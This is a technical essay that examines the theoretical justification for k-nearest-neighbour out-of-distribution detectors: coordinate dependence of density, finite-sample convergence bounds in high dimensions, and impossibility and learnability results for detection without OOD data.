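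Even when low-density rejection is the best fixed rule, a randomised rule may do better. El-Yaniv and Nisenson simulated opponents whose distributions had to have a minimum Kullback–Leibler divergence from P, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The simulation had 50 possible events and limited false alarms to 5%. Both kinds of rule did badly when the minimum divergence was small. Randomised rules had clearly lower worst-case miss rates until the divergence became large. A detector with one threshold on r_k does not randomise, so it lacks this advantage.

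### Uniform in which coordinates?

These arguments all use volume, which depends on how one measures the inputs. For example, if one number x between 0 and 1 describes each ID input, with density p(x) = 2x, then small values are rare, and the low-density rule with a 5% false alarm rate flags x below 0.224.

The same inputs can be described by y = x² without losing information, since x can be recovered from y. Changing coordinates divides the density by the local stretching factor, here the derivative 2x. The new density is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, so no input is more suspicious than any other. With y = x⁴, the stretching factor is 4x³ and the density is 1/(2x²), which falls as x grows. The low-density rule then flags x above 0.975 and accepts the small values it flagged when the inputs were described by x.

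"OOD inputs are uniform" therefore means something different in each system, and the two rules have very different detection rates depending on which version is true.

| OOD inputs are uniform in | Detection rate if x < 0.224 is flagged | Detection rate if x > 0.975 is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| x | 22.4% | 2.5% |
| x² | 5% | 5% |
| x⁴ | 0.25% | 9.75% |

The wider Neyman–Pearson class has the same problem. The ratio q/p does not depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor divides both densities and cancels. But p does depend on them, so the condition that the ratio never increases as p increases can hold in one coordinate system and fail in another. If OOD inputs are uniform in x, the ratio is 1/(2x), which falls as the density of x rises but rises with the density of y = x⁴.

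Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove a general version. For any ID density p that is positive over a convex region, and any continuous score s that stays above some positive minimum, they construct an invertible change of coordinates after which the density at each point equals its score. The construction changes only the last coordinate, stretching it by a factor of p/s at each point, which turns a density of p into p/(p/s) = s. In the example above, setting s to 1 gives exactly y = x². Changing a single coordinate can therefore produce any ranking of inputs that such a score can express.

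Le Lan and Dinh show that training the encoder so that ID features follow a fixed, well-understood distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, isn't enough to avoid this. With two or more features, they can swap any two points without changing the overall distribution. They map the distribution to a uniform one, rotate a small neighbourhood so that the two points change places, then undo the first map. An ordinary ship and a house number could trade densities this way without changing the distribution of ID features.

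These maps are artificial, and nobody designs an encoder to defeat density estimates. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) tested how coordinate changes affect actual anomaly detectors in particle physics, where researchers search collider data for events that known physics does not explain. In the simplest test, ordinary events followed a Gaussian centred at 0 and anomalies a Gaussian centred at 1. An autoencoder, which scores inputs by how badly it reconstructs them after compression, and a direct density model both worked reasonably well. Both failed after a change of coordinates made the ordinary events uniform. Under another transformation, both systematically discarded the anomalies. A classifier that estimated a likelihood ratio from one sample of ordinary events and another containing 10% anomalies performed equally well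 in all three coordinate systems.

Kasieczka and colleagues chose those transformations to be extreme. With realistic collider measurements, the effect was smaller but not negligible. They also note that linear transformations preserve the ranking of the true densities, because they change volumes by the same factor everywhere. But a neighbour detector works from a finite sample, and stretching one feature and not the others can change which stored points are closest.

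Having many features makes density more sensitive to mild stretching. Suppose one encoder spreads the ships out twice as widely as another does, in all 511 directions on the sphere. The density among the ships is then lower by a factor of 2^511, or about 10^154. The distance r_k only doubles, but that could easily push the ships past the threshold, or let OOD inputs pass if the threshold is raised to accommodate the ships. The detector's own scaling step, which mattered so much on ImageNet, also changes the geometry, though not invertibly.

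### Two replies

Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector's results should not depend on how the inputs are represented, just as a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat in another file format. Someone could reject this principle, because people who use nearest neighbours choose features whose distances they expect to reflect similarity. For these users, the representation carries information, and a detector that ignored it would be worse. This seems a reasonable defence of the detector, but it doesn't support the claim of having no prior information, because the choice of features contains that information. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that users should make such prior knowledge explicit.

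Another reply, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the OOD inputs that matter mostly lie outside the support of the ID distribution. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the source of CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true ID density at a house number is zero, and it stays zero under any invertible change of coordinates. A perfect density model would therefore separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures in any coordinates. In well-known cases, density models trained on CIFAR-10 rate house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 pictures. On this view, errors in the estimated density cause these failures.

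Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either collection makes the supports overlap. That is correct, but the overlap might be too small to matter much. A more serious difficulty is that a neighbour detector works on features, where supports that are separate among pictures may overlap. And with a finite sample, the detector can use only distances, which depend on the coordinates even when the separation of the true supports does not. Still, the assumption of separate supports, unlike that of uniformity, survives a change of coordinates.

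The other way to remove the dependence on coordinates is to choose a reference distribution openly and rank inputs by the ratio of ID density to reference density. Le Lan and Dinh recommend this but acknowledge that it requires "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed". Steinwart and colleagues had already taken this approach. They accept that a uniform reference may be reasonable without further knowledge, but say that other references are sometimes more appropriate. Their method also works when one can only sample from the reference.

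### A particular assumption

The best argument for treating the uniform distribution as special is symmetry. The scaled features lie on a sphere, and the uniform distribution is the only one on that sphere that stays the same under every rotation. If all directions in feature space were equivalent, this symmetry would single it out.

Directions in a trained encoder do differ. Sun and colleagues ran their main experiments on ResNets, a common type of image network. A standard ResNet sets negative values to zero and then averages just before it outputs its features, so no feature is negative. With 512 features, every input therefore lands in the same 1/2^512 of the sphere, or about 10^−154. So no collection of pictures could be uniform over the sphere outside the dense ID region.

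The obvious fix is to assume that OOD inputs are uniform over the part of the sphere that inputs can reach. This leaves the ranking by density unchanged but raises the OOD density c0 by a factor of roughly 2^512, which cuts the threshold on r_k by about half under the formula in Theorem 6.1. Changing the assumed share of OOD inputs barely moved the threshold. So a user who wanted to set the threshold from the theorem would need to know where OOD inputs can lie much more accurately than how common they are.

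There is also a tension between being OOD-agnostic and being training-agnostic. Suppose two encoders' features are related by a nonlinear map that stretches some regions more than others. If a fixed collection of OOD pictures has uniform features under one encoder, it will not under the other. The uniform model can therefore hold for some pairs of encoder and out-distribution, but not for the same pictures under every encoder. The algebra of Theorem 6.1 is valid whether or not the uniform model holds.

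The model is therefore an assumption about how an encoder arranges unfamiliar inputs. The Neyman–Pearson argument shows that a weaker assumption would be enough, namely that in the chosen encoder's features, OOD inputs are more common relative to ID inputs where ID inputs are sparser. This may well be true of many encoders and many OOD inputs, since developers train encoders to group familiar things together. But it depends on how training affects inputs the encoder has never seen, and the proof gives no evidence about that because it applies equally to an untrained network.

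## Finite-sample proofs that neighbour distance tracks density

The arguments for flagging low-density inputs concern the true ID density, but a detector has only the neighbour distance r_k, calculated from a limited number of training inputs. The arguments therefore apply to the detector only if r_k tracks the density closely enough. Several theorems show that it does given enough data, but for encoders with hundreds of features they require far more data than anyone has. A better argument for the detector treats the distance as the quantity of interest, without converting it to a density.

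### Noise and blur

The ball that reaches the k-th neighbour holds about k/n of the in-distribution probability, but the exact share depends on which inputs are in the training set. Zhao and Lai use a standard result that this share follows a beta distribution, which implies a typical relative deviation of about 1/√k. The density estimate is therefore off by around 100% when k is 1, 14% when k is 50 and 3% when k is 1,000.

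Raising k reduces this noise but enlarges the ball, so the estimate averages the density over a wider area. If the invented circle has 1,000 training points, the density at the centre of the middle arc is 0.05. With k = 10 the ball stays inside the arc, and the estimate is about right on average but typically off by a third. With k = 200 the noise falls to 7%, but the middle arc holds only about 100 training points, so the ball extends into the dense arc and the estimate rises to about 0.087. Small clusters have a similar problem. If a training set contains 30 nearly identical photographs of a rare aircraft, the density there is very high. But with k = 50, the 50th neighbour of a 31st such photograph lies outside the cluster, so the detector may flag it.

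Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry's convergence proof covers one point at a time. *The modal age of Statistics* (2018) gives conditions from Devroye and Wagner (1977) under which the largest error over all points goes to zero: the density is uniformly continuous, k/n goes to zero, and k grows faster than log n. A fixed k = 1 does not meet these conditions.

In *Optimal rates for k-NN density and mode estimation*, Dasgupta and Kpotufe (2014) worked out how fast k should grow with the sample size n. If the density near a point changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power β, the best k in d dimensions is of order n^(2β/(2β+d)). Ignoring constants, for β = 1 and n = 50,000 this is about 1,400 neighbours in one dimension and about one in 511 dimensions. With that many dimensions, even a ball holding very few points is wide, so blur is the much larger problem.

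### The convergence rate that Sun and colleagues cite

The convergence rate that Sun and colleagues attribute to Zhao and Lai puts the expected error of p̂_in at a smaller order than

(k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + 1/√k.

The original theorem is weaker than this statement. It assumes that the ID density has bounded support with a boundary of limited area, lies between two positive constants on that support, and is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. Under these assumptions, Zhao and Lai show that the error, added up over the whole support, is at most a constant times ((k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√k) in d dimensions. The first term represents blur and the second represents noise.

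The total error can be small while the error at some points stays large. At a flat edge of the support, half of the ball around a point lies outside the support, so the estimate is about half the true density however large n is. Zhao and Lai prove that if the support is unknown, no method can make the largest error go to zero for every density with such an edge. Devroye and Wagner avoid this problem by assuming a density without jumps. "Smaller order" is also wrong, because where the density is flat, the noise alone is about 1/√k. Sun and colleagues give k/n → 0 as the condition for convergence, but k must also grow for their second term to go to zero.

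A more serious problem for OOD detection is that the total covers only the support. Under these conditions the ID density must stop abruptly at an edge, and the theorem does not address the estimate beyond that edge, where many OOD inputs may lie. Zhao and Lai have another theorem, for densities that fade smoothly, which bounds the largest error everywhere, including the tails. That bound suits detection better, and its blur term is smaller, at (k/n)^(2/d).

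None of this matters much at the paper's own settings. For CIFAR-10, with m = 512, k = 50 and n = 50,000, the blur term is (1/1,000)^(1/511), or about 0.987. For ImageNet, with m = 2,048, k = 1,000 and over a million training pictures, it is about 0.997. Even the better exponent 2/d gives 0.973 for CIFAR-10. Each value multiplies an unknown constant, so it is not itself an error. But the term would equal 1 if every training picture counted as a neighbour (k = n), so using 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures lowers the bound on blur by only 1.3%.

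| Dimensions | Blur term when k/n is 1/1,000 | Extra training data needed to halve it, with k fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 32 times as much |
| 10 | 0.50 | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | 0.71 | about a million times |
| 50 | 0.87 | about 10^15 times |
| 511 | 0.987 | about 10^154 times |

A different density estimator would not solve this. Zhao and Lai prove that, for the worst densities meeting their conditions, any method's total error is at least a constant times n^(−1/(d+2)). For n = 50,000 pictures and d = 511 dimensions, n^(−1/(d+2)) is 0.979.

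Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), two of whom helped develop the detector, later acknowledged the difficulty in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They consider 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube needs sides of about 0.996 to hold ten of the points, so the neighbourhood covers nearly the full range of every dimension. They prove that the average estimated density in the high-density region exceeds the average in the low-density region by at least the true gap, minus an error with the same two terms. Because this result concerns only averages, a few inputs with enormous estimated densities could produce a large gap even if the detector ranked most inputs badly.

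Their remedy is to train the classifier so that each class depends on a small subset of the features. When the ID data was CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this lowered FPR95 from 47.21% to 31.25%. This large improvement is weak evidence about dimension, because the detector still measured distances between full feature vectors. The training may have reduced the number of directions in which features vary, or separated the classes better in some other way.

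### A threshold that catches every zero-density input

The detection guarantee from Bahri and colleagues looks much closer to what a user wants. It treats inputs as OOD only where the ID density f is zero, and assumes that f changes by at most C times the distance to the power β, with β between 0 and 1. With v_d for the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions, they set

r = (k / (2C n v_d))^(1/(β+d)) and λ = 5C^(d/(β+d)) × (k / (n v_d))^(β/(β+d)).

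Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, every point with zero density has r_k above r, and every point with r_k of at least r has density at most λ. Flagging inputs with r_k above r therefore catches every OOD input, and any false alarms are ID inputs with density at most λ.

The proof compares the probability inside a ball of radius r with k/n, the fraction of the n training points that k neighbours make up. Around a point of zero density, the density inside the ball is at most Cr^β and the ball's volume is v_d r^d, so the probability inside is at most Cr^β × v_d r^d. The proof chooses r so that this bound equals k/(2n). If the sample is large enough to rule out a big fluctuation, fewer than k training points fall inside the ball, so r_k, the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, is larger than r. Around a point with density above λ, a similar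 calculation gives a probability of at least 2k/n, so the ball holds at least k points and r_k is at most r.

This works well in one dimension. Suppose the ID density rises in a straight line from zero at −1 to a peak of 1 at 0, then falls in a straight line back to zero at 1. Here β = 1, C = 1 and v_1 = 2. With k/n = 0.01, r is 0.05 and λ is 0.35. The detector flags everything outside the interval and, in practice, only about 1% of ID inputs, although the theorem's upper bound is 12.5%.

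With many dimensions the same threshold flags everything. This follows from the theorem's own assumptions when β = 1:

1. If the density peaks at M and falls by at most C per unit of distance, a cone of height M and base radius M/C fits underneath it.
2. The cone contains v_d M^(d+1) / ((d+1)C^d) of probability. This cannot exceed 1, which limits how large M can be for a given C.
3. A ball of radius r holds at most M v_d r^d of the ID probability. With the limit on M and the theorem's r, this is at most (d+1)^(1/(d+1)) × (k/2n)^(d/(d+1)).

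For d = 512 and k/n = 1/1,000, the result is 0.051%. Even at the densest possible point, an average of about 26 of 50,000 training points fall within r, fewer than the required k = 50. So r_k exceeds r practically everywhere, and the detector flags practically every input, whether ID or OOD. The cut-off λ is then more than four times the highest density, so the second half of the theorem is true only because it applies to no inputs. At this k/n, the average number of points within r is below k everywhere when d is 14 or more.

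Corollary 1 turns the theorem into a bound on the false alarm rate. It also assumes that the share of ID inputs with density at most t is no more than C_η t^η, for some η between 0 and 1. Substituting λ for t gives a bound of C_η λ^η. The published bound, C_η λ, omits the exponent and is right only if η = 1. If λ is 0.01, η is 0.5 and C_η is 1, the correct bound is 10% and the published one is 1%.

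All of these results also require

k ≥ 2^8 × log(2/δ)² × d × log n.

With δ = 0.05, d = 512 and n = 50,000, the condition requires about 19 million neighbours from a training set of 50,000. At that sample size, the required k exceeds n for any d of 2 or more. With d = 512, the training set would need about 31 million inputs before the required k no longer exceeded n. The constant should be 2^10, because the first step of the proof needs k/(2n) to cover the sampling error. Dasgupta and Kpotufe, whose techniques the proof borrows, include the extra factor of four in the corresponding lemma.

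Such constants are conservative because they must hold for every possible ball at once, and a detector may work well with far fewer neighbours. Bahri and colleagues use k = 1 in their experiments, a setting their theorems do not cover. They found that larger values lowered AUROC slightly, and they recommend 1 as the default.

### Do features have fewer dimensions than they appear to?

The usual reply to these figures is that the number of features overstates the difficulty. The intrinsic dimension of a set of features is the number of directions in which they vary locally. A curve in a 512-dimensional space has intrinsic dimension 1, because one number is enough to locate a point on it. If the features have intrinsic dimension 5 instead of 511, the blur term falls from 0.987 to 0.25.

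Jiang (2017), in *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN*, studies data on a manifold, meaning a smooth curved surface of any dimension inside the feature space. Density here means probability per unit of area on that surface. The k-th neighbour density estimate converges at a rate that depends on the surface's dimension, not on the number of features. Jiang assumes that the surface is compact, does not bend too sharply and has no edge. The bounds hold at the training points, all of which lie on the surface, so they do not cover an OOD input that lies off it.

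The intrinsic dimension would have to be very low for the finite-sample theorems to be useful. With 20 dimensions, the blur term is still 0.71, and Bahri and colleagues' condition would require about 750,000 neighbours when n is 50,000.

The dimension is also hard to estimate. *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) describes networks as mapping images to surfaces of much lower dimension, and estimates that dimension, d, from neighbour distances. The number of neighbours within a given distance grows as that distance to the power d. If the 100th neighbour is 7% farther away than the 50th, d is about 10. If it is only 0.14% farther away, d is about 511.

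Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be badly wrong. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching one coordinate by a large factor brings the measured dimension close to one without changing the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that two common estimators severely underestimate high dimensions, and that the shortfall grows with the true dimension.

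They also prove that the estimates do not follow the true dimension from layer to layer. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a map cannot turn a curve into a surface, so the true dimension can stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but never rise. Yet the estimates typically rise through the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer reproduced this rise in three language models and in image classifiers, including when they measured each ImageNet class separately. A constant bias could not explain it, because the true dimension is flat or falling.

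This result partly supports the reply, because it means that features cannot have a higher intrinsic dimension than the pictures they come from. If natural pictures have few dimensions, so do their features. But the result also removes much of the evidence for any particular value of that dimension. The estimates may still describe how quickly neighbours accumulate at the distances a detector uses, but the convergence theorems concern the limit as the balls shrink towards a point, and one cannot safely extrapolate the estimates that far.

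Different classes may also have different dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer cite work by Brown and colleagues in which the estimated dimension varied between classes in several image collections. If images of ships vary in 5 directions and images of cats in 20, density is probability per unit of 5-dimensional volume for ships and per unit of 20-dimensional volume for cats. These densities have no common scale, so one threshold on r_k does not correspond to one density cut-off.

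### Ranking without estimating density

A detector with a threshold needs only to put inputs in the right order. It can rank them correctly even if every density estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, provided the factor is the same everywhere. Bahri and colleagues' ranking result, their Theorem 2, specifies how large a density gap is enough. If the density at x_1 exceeds the density at x_2 by more than

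A × [16 log(2/δ) √(d log n) / √k + (k/n)^(1/d)],

then r_k is smaller at x_1 than at x_2, for all pairs of points at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant A depends on the unknown density.

The proof derives this ranking by bounding the error of the density estimate at both points, so it has the same problems as density estimation. With the CIFAR-10 settings and δ = 0.05, the first term in the brackets is about 620 and the second is 0.987. The second term is also too small where the density approaches zero. Training points lie on only one side of the outer edge of the support, but on both sides of the bottom of a valley between two clusters. A point just inside the edge can therefore have a larger r_k than the bottom of the valley, even if the density at the bottom is zero. Using the exponent β/(β+d) from Theorem 1 would fix the argument, and the change is negligible with 512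 dimensions.

Gu and colleagues avoid density estimation by comparing r_k with its population counterpart, the radius of the smallest ball around a point that holds a fraction k/n of the true ID distribution. For CIFAR-10, that fraction is 0.1%. The two radii differ only by sampling error, because the blur is already part of the population radius.

Their Theorem 3.3 bounds the largest difference over all points by K(b² + b√(k/n)), where

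b² = (4/n) × [(d+1) log 2n + log(8/δ)].

The dimension now multiplies 1/n instead of appearing in an exponent. With 512 dimensions, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.49K, which is loose given that two unit vectors are at most 2 apart. With a million training inputs and the same k/n, it falls to about 0.035K. By contrast, halving the blur term for density needed 10^154 times more data.

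At the training points themselves, the formula does not include the dimension, and the bound is about 0.004K for n = 50,000. This is because the distances from one fixed point to all the other training points are independent random numbers, however many features are used to compute them. The same reasoning applies to a new input drawn independently of the training data. K comes from an assumption that slightly enlarging any of these balls always captures some extra probability. It can be large if there is an empty gap around a point at the edge of its ball.

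This view explains why k = 1 can work despite 100% noise in the density estimate. With many features, a small change in distance changes the density estimate greatly, so even a large error in density corresponds to a small error in distance. Distance is therefore easy to estimate in high dimensions, even though density is nearly impossible to estimate. With k = 1, sampling error typically changes the distance by around 6% in 20 dimensions and 0.25% in 511.

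It also fits an experiment by Sun and colleagues. They kept only 1% of the ImageNet training features and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, which leaves k/n unchanged. The noise term 1/√k rose tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.32, but FPR95 barely changed, from 38.47% to 39.18% with one encoder and from 54.68% to 54.32% with another. One would expect this if the detector works by measuring the distance to a fixed share of the ID data.

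A stable distance is useful only if it separates normal from anomalous points, so Gu and colleagues also ask when the population radius does this, assuming that the two supports are a distance η apart. Suppose that a ball of radius s around a normal point holds at least a × s^b of the normal probability, where b acts as the intrinsic dimension. If the training data contains no anomalies, the normal point's radius is at most (k/(na))^(1/b), and an anomaly's radius is at least η because no training data lies closer. The detector classifies the normal point correctly if (k/(na))^(1/b) is smaller than η by enough to allow for sampling error. Gu and colleagues call the region where this holds the "safety zone", and mistakes can occur only outside it, towards the edge of the normal support. Their theorem also allows anomalies in the training data, provided they make up a smaller share than k/n.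 Otherwise, identical anomalies could be one another's k nearest neighbours.

The dimension appears in the exponent again. If the normal points fill a ball of radius one evenly, a is 1 near the centre and the gap η must exceed (k/n)^(1/b), which gives the figures in the table above. With 5 dimensions, a gap of 0.25 is enough to protect points near the centre, while with 511 the gap must be almost as large as the ball's radius. More training data reduces the sampling error quickly, but it lowers the required gap only if k/n also falls, and with 511 dimensions the gap barely shrinks even then.

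Gu and colleagues' experiments on six real datasets are consistent with this. Ranking points by k-th neighbour distance gave AUROCs of about 98% on the two datasets with 30 and 33 dimensions, and between 54% and 68% on the four with 500 or more. The comparison is only suggestive because the datasets differ in much more than dimension. Dividing each point's distance by the typical distance among its neighbours helps when some normal regions are more spread out than others. It raised AUROC by 12 to 16 percentage points on three of the four high-dimensional datasets, but lowered it from 98% to 69% on one of the low-dimensional ones.

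## Proofs that detection cannot be guaranteed in general, and when it can

Gu and colleagues' safety zone depends on a gap between normal and anomalous inputs. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because no detector can do better than chance on every possible out-distribution. If the user knows how wide the gap is, a nearest-neighbour detector can catch every OOD input, but it also raises false alarms, and with many features it can raise a huge number of them.

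### Every score has a blind spot

A detector reduces each input to a single score, and many inputs share the same score. Zhang and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that for any score where inputs with the same value still differ from one another, there is an out-distribution Q, different from the ID distribution P, whose detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC is then 50%, even if the score is computed from exact knowledge of P.

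The proof constructs Q from P:

1. Drawing an ID input amounts to drawing a score first, and then drawing an input from among those with that score.
2. Leave the first step alone. In the second, make some of the inputs with a given score rarer and the rest more common.
3. The new distribution Q differs from P but produces exactly the same distribution of scores.
4. Any threshold therefore flags the same share of inputs from Q as from P.

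In one example, P is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and the score is the ID density, which depends only on the distance from the centre. The out-distribution is formed by moving every point onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The density score cannot tell ID inputs from OOD inputs, even though OOD inputs always lie on that line and ID inputs practically never do. Distance from the diagonal would separate them perfectly, but that score would miss other out-distributions.

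The same thing happens to r_k if ID features are uniform on a circle and all OOD features fall on the upper half. With unlimited training data, the distance that captures a fixed share of the data is the same everywhere on the circle, so r_k cannot separate OOD inputs from ID ones. With a finite training set, r_k varies around the circle, but only because the training points happen to be unevenly spaced. Every rotation of the training set is equally likely, so the detection rate averaged over training sets equals the false alarm rate. This holds for every out-distribution on the circle, even one concentrated at a single point.

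For k = 1, each training set also has an OOD distribution that r_1 cannot distinguish from the ID distribution. Between two adjacent stored points, r_1 is symmetric about the midpoint, so if OOD inputs are uniform over the clockwise halves of these gaps, their distances have exactly the same distribution as those of ID inputs.

The proposition applies to detectors that judge one input at a time. Twenty inputs in a row from the upper half of the circle would be strong evidence of a change, since ID inputs would produce such a run about one time in a million. But a detector that decides whether to pass each input to a classifier usually cannot wait for twenty inputs.

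### Do overlapping distributions count as OOD?

One reply is that inputs from the upper half of the circle are not OOD in any useful sense. Each could equally well have been an ID input, so we have no particular reason to expect the classifier to fail on it. A shift like this can still matter, for example if the classifier is less accurate on the upper half, but it isn't what most people want an OOD detector to find.

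Similarly, Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues states that no test can separate two distributions without error if their supports overlap. On the circle, for example, even a detector that knows the OOD inputs come from the upper half cannot get an AUROC above 75%. The proposition requires both distributions to have densities where they overlap. In the diagonal example, the supports overlap, but a test of whether an input lies exactly on the line makes no errors. Zhang and colleagues think the supports of CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers are disjoint, but acknowledge that this is "untestable".

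If the ID and OOD distributions have disjoint supports, perfect detection is possible for someone who knows P exactly, but a very good estimate of P may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues consider a million equally likely ID inputs and 10,000 OOD inputs. A model that moves 1% of the total probability from the ID inputs to the OOD inputs gives each OOD input a probability of 1 in a million and each ID input 0.99 in a million, so it ranks every OOD input as more familiar than every ID input. Yet the model generates an OOD input only 1% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on ID data falls only from −13.816 to −13.826.

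Knowledge of the out-distribution made a large difference in one of their experiments. They trained a density model on pictures of clothing and used it to detect handwritten digits. Its AUROC was 9.7%, far worse than chance. They then trained the same kind of model to give digits low density as well, and the AUROC rose to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of new clothing pictures fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The model was therefore flexible enough to fit clothing and still give digits low density, but training on clothing alone did not produce that result.

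### Learning from ID data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what any learner can achieve when its training data contains no OOD inputs. In their framework, a learner receives n ID inputs and picks a detection rule from a fixed set. The ID distribution and out-distribution can be any pair from a set of allowed pairs. A rule's total error is (1 − ε) times its false alarm rate plus ε times its miss rate, and the learner does not know ε. (They also count ID inputs that the rule puts in the wrong class, which makes no difference here.) Detection is learnable if, as n grows, the expected total error approaches that of the best rule in the fixed set, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair.

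Their Theorem 4 states that if every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable with any set of rules that divides the inputs in more than one way. To see why, suppose again that ID inputs are uniform on the circle and OOD inputs fall on the upper half. Accepting everything gives a total error of ε, and flagging the upper half gives (1 − ε)/2. The best achievable error is the smaller of the two, which rises from 0 at ε = 0 to 1/3 at ε = 1/3, then falls back to 0 at ε = 1.

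The learner's rule cannot depend on ε, so its total error is a straight line in ε. To match the minimum error at both ends of the range, the rule would need no false alarms and no misses. Its error would then also be zero at ε = 1/3, which is impossible because the minimum there is 1/3. Fang and colleagues illustrated this with an energy-based detector, which scores inputs from a classifier's outputs. When the distributions overlapped, increasing the training set from 15,000 to 25,000 inputs did not bring the detector's straight error line into agreement with the bent line of minimum error.

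This obstacle comes from not knowing ε, so it would remain even if the learner knew both distributions exactly. It may not matter to a user who cares about AUROC, which does not depend on ε. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, therefore proves a similar theorem for AUROC, where the obstacle is not knowing the out-distribution.

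Suppose the ID distribution is uniform on a circle, and the out-distribution is uniform on either the upper half or the lower half. An equal mixture of the two out-distributions is identical to the ID distribution, so every score has an AUROC of 50% against it. The AUROC against an equal mixture is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, so any fixed score averages exactly 50% over the two halves, although a score designed for either half would reach 75% on it. More ID data cannot help, because the ID distribution is the same in both cases.

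### Rules with limited flexibility

Fang and colleagues then allow only pairs with disjoint supports. According to their Theorem 5, detection can still be unlearnable if the set of rules has finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is by the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. It is 2 for rules that accept an interval on a line and flag the rest. These rules can divide two points in all four ways, but they cannot accept the outer two of three points and flag the middle one.

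Suppose half of all ID inputs equal 1, the other half equal 3, and every OOD input equals 2. Accepting the interval from 1 to 3 gives a total error of ε, and accepting only one of the two ID points gives (1 − ε)/2. These are the same two lines as on the circle, although the supports no longer overlap. The intervals are simply not flexible enough to avoid both kinds of error. (Theorem 5 also requires that, for each input, some rule flags it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Intervals satisfy both conditions.)

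This theorem does not apply to a nearest-neighbour detector, because the detector can accept any subset of a finite set of points and flag the rest. It does so if it stores each point to be accepted k times, where k is the number of neighbours it uses, and its threshold is below the smallest distance between any two points in the set. The VC dimension of neighbour rules is therefore infinite if there is no limit on the number of stored points. This argument does not apply to a detector with three fixed class centres.

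Fang and colleagues show that some sufficiently large fully connected neural network can learn detection with disjoint supports exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures, and a learner could in principle see all the ID ones and memorise them. Memorisation seems unlikely to explain how detectors work in practice.

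Their more useful positive results restrict the distributions. One assumes that an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between 1/b and b everywhere in the space, for some constant b, and that some rule in the set makes no errors. If the rules also have limited complexity, detection is learnable with error that shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√n. Under these assumptions, the OOD density lies between 2/b and 2b wherever ID inputs do not occur. This is a looser form of the uniform model, and it rules out both tight clusters of OOD inputs and large empty regions.

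Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm" and that different situations call for different detectors. Yixuan Li is an author of both this paper and the nearest-neighbour paper of the same year, which contains the remark about the universality of OOD data. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Theorem 6.1 gives no detection rate, but the remark could easily lead a reader to expect more than Fang and colleagues' theorems allow.

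### Disjoint supports are not enough

Since the finite-VC theorem does not cover neighbour rules, one might hope that a flexible enough learner needs only disjoint supports. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it needs more. Their result places no limit on the set of rules and lets the learner know ε. The learner may even decide for itself when it has collected enough data. The proof compares two scenarios:

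1. In the first scenario, ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner settles on a rule after some finite number of samples.
2. Choose any point y between 0 and 1, and a tiny interval around it. In the second scenario, ID inputs never fall in that interval (their probability moves to the distant point 3), and every OOD input equals y.
3. A finite sample almost never lands in so small an interval. The learner therefore sees the same data in both scenarios and is equally likely to accept y in each.
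4. If it accepts y in the second scenario, it misses every OOD input, and its total error is at least ε. To keep its expected total error down to λ, it can accept y with a probability of at most λ/ε.
5. This is true of every y. In the first scenario, the learner therefore accepts at most a share λ/ε of ID inputs on average, so λ is at least (1 − ε)(1 − λ/ε). Rearranging gives λ ≥ ε(1 − ε).

If 10% of inputs are OOD, no learner can guarantee an expected total error below 9%. Accepting everything already achieves 10%.

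Fang and colleagues conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if, for every ID distribution, a single rule in the set could keep both error rates close to their minimum. Garov and Chaudhuri's scenarios refute this. A set of rules that each flag one point and accept everything else has a VC dimension of 1. For each pair of distributions in the proof, some rule in the set makes no errors, but the learner cannot work out from the training data which point to flag.

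The supports in these scenarios are a positive distance apart, which is a stronger condition than being disjoint. The learner fails because that distance can be arbitrarily small and cannot be determined from the ID data.

### A known gap

Suppose the user knows a distance τ such that every OOD input lies farther than τ from every possible ID input. Garov and Chaudhuri's learner accepts a new input if it is within τ of at least one training point. This makes the learner a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

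This detector detects every OOD input, because the training points are ID inputs and so no OOD input can be within τ of one. This holds for every out-distribution beyond the gap and for any amount of training data, even a single point. Unlike Theorem 6.1, this result guarantees actual detections, and it does not assume that OOD inputs are uniform or that ID inputs have a density.

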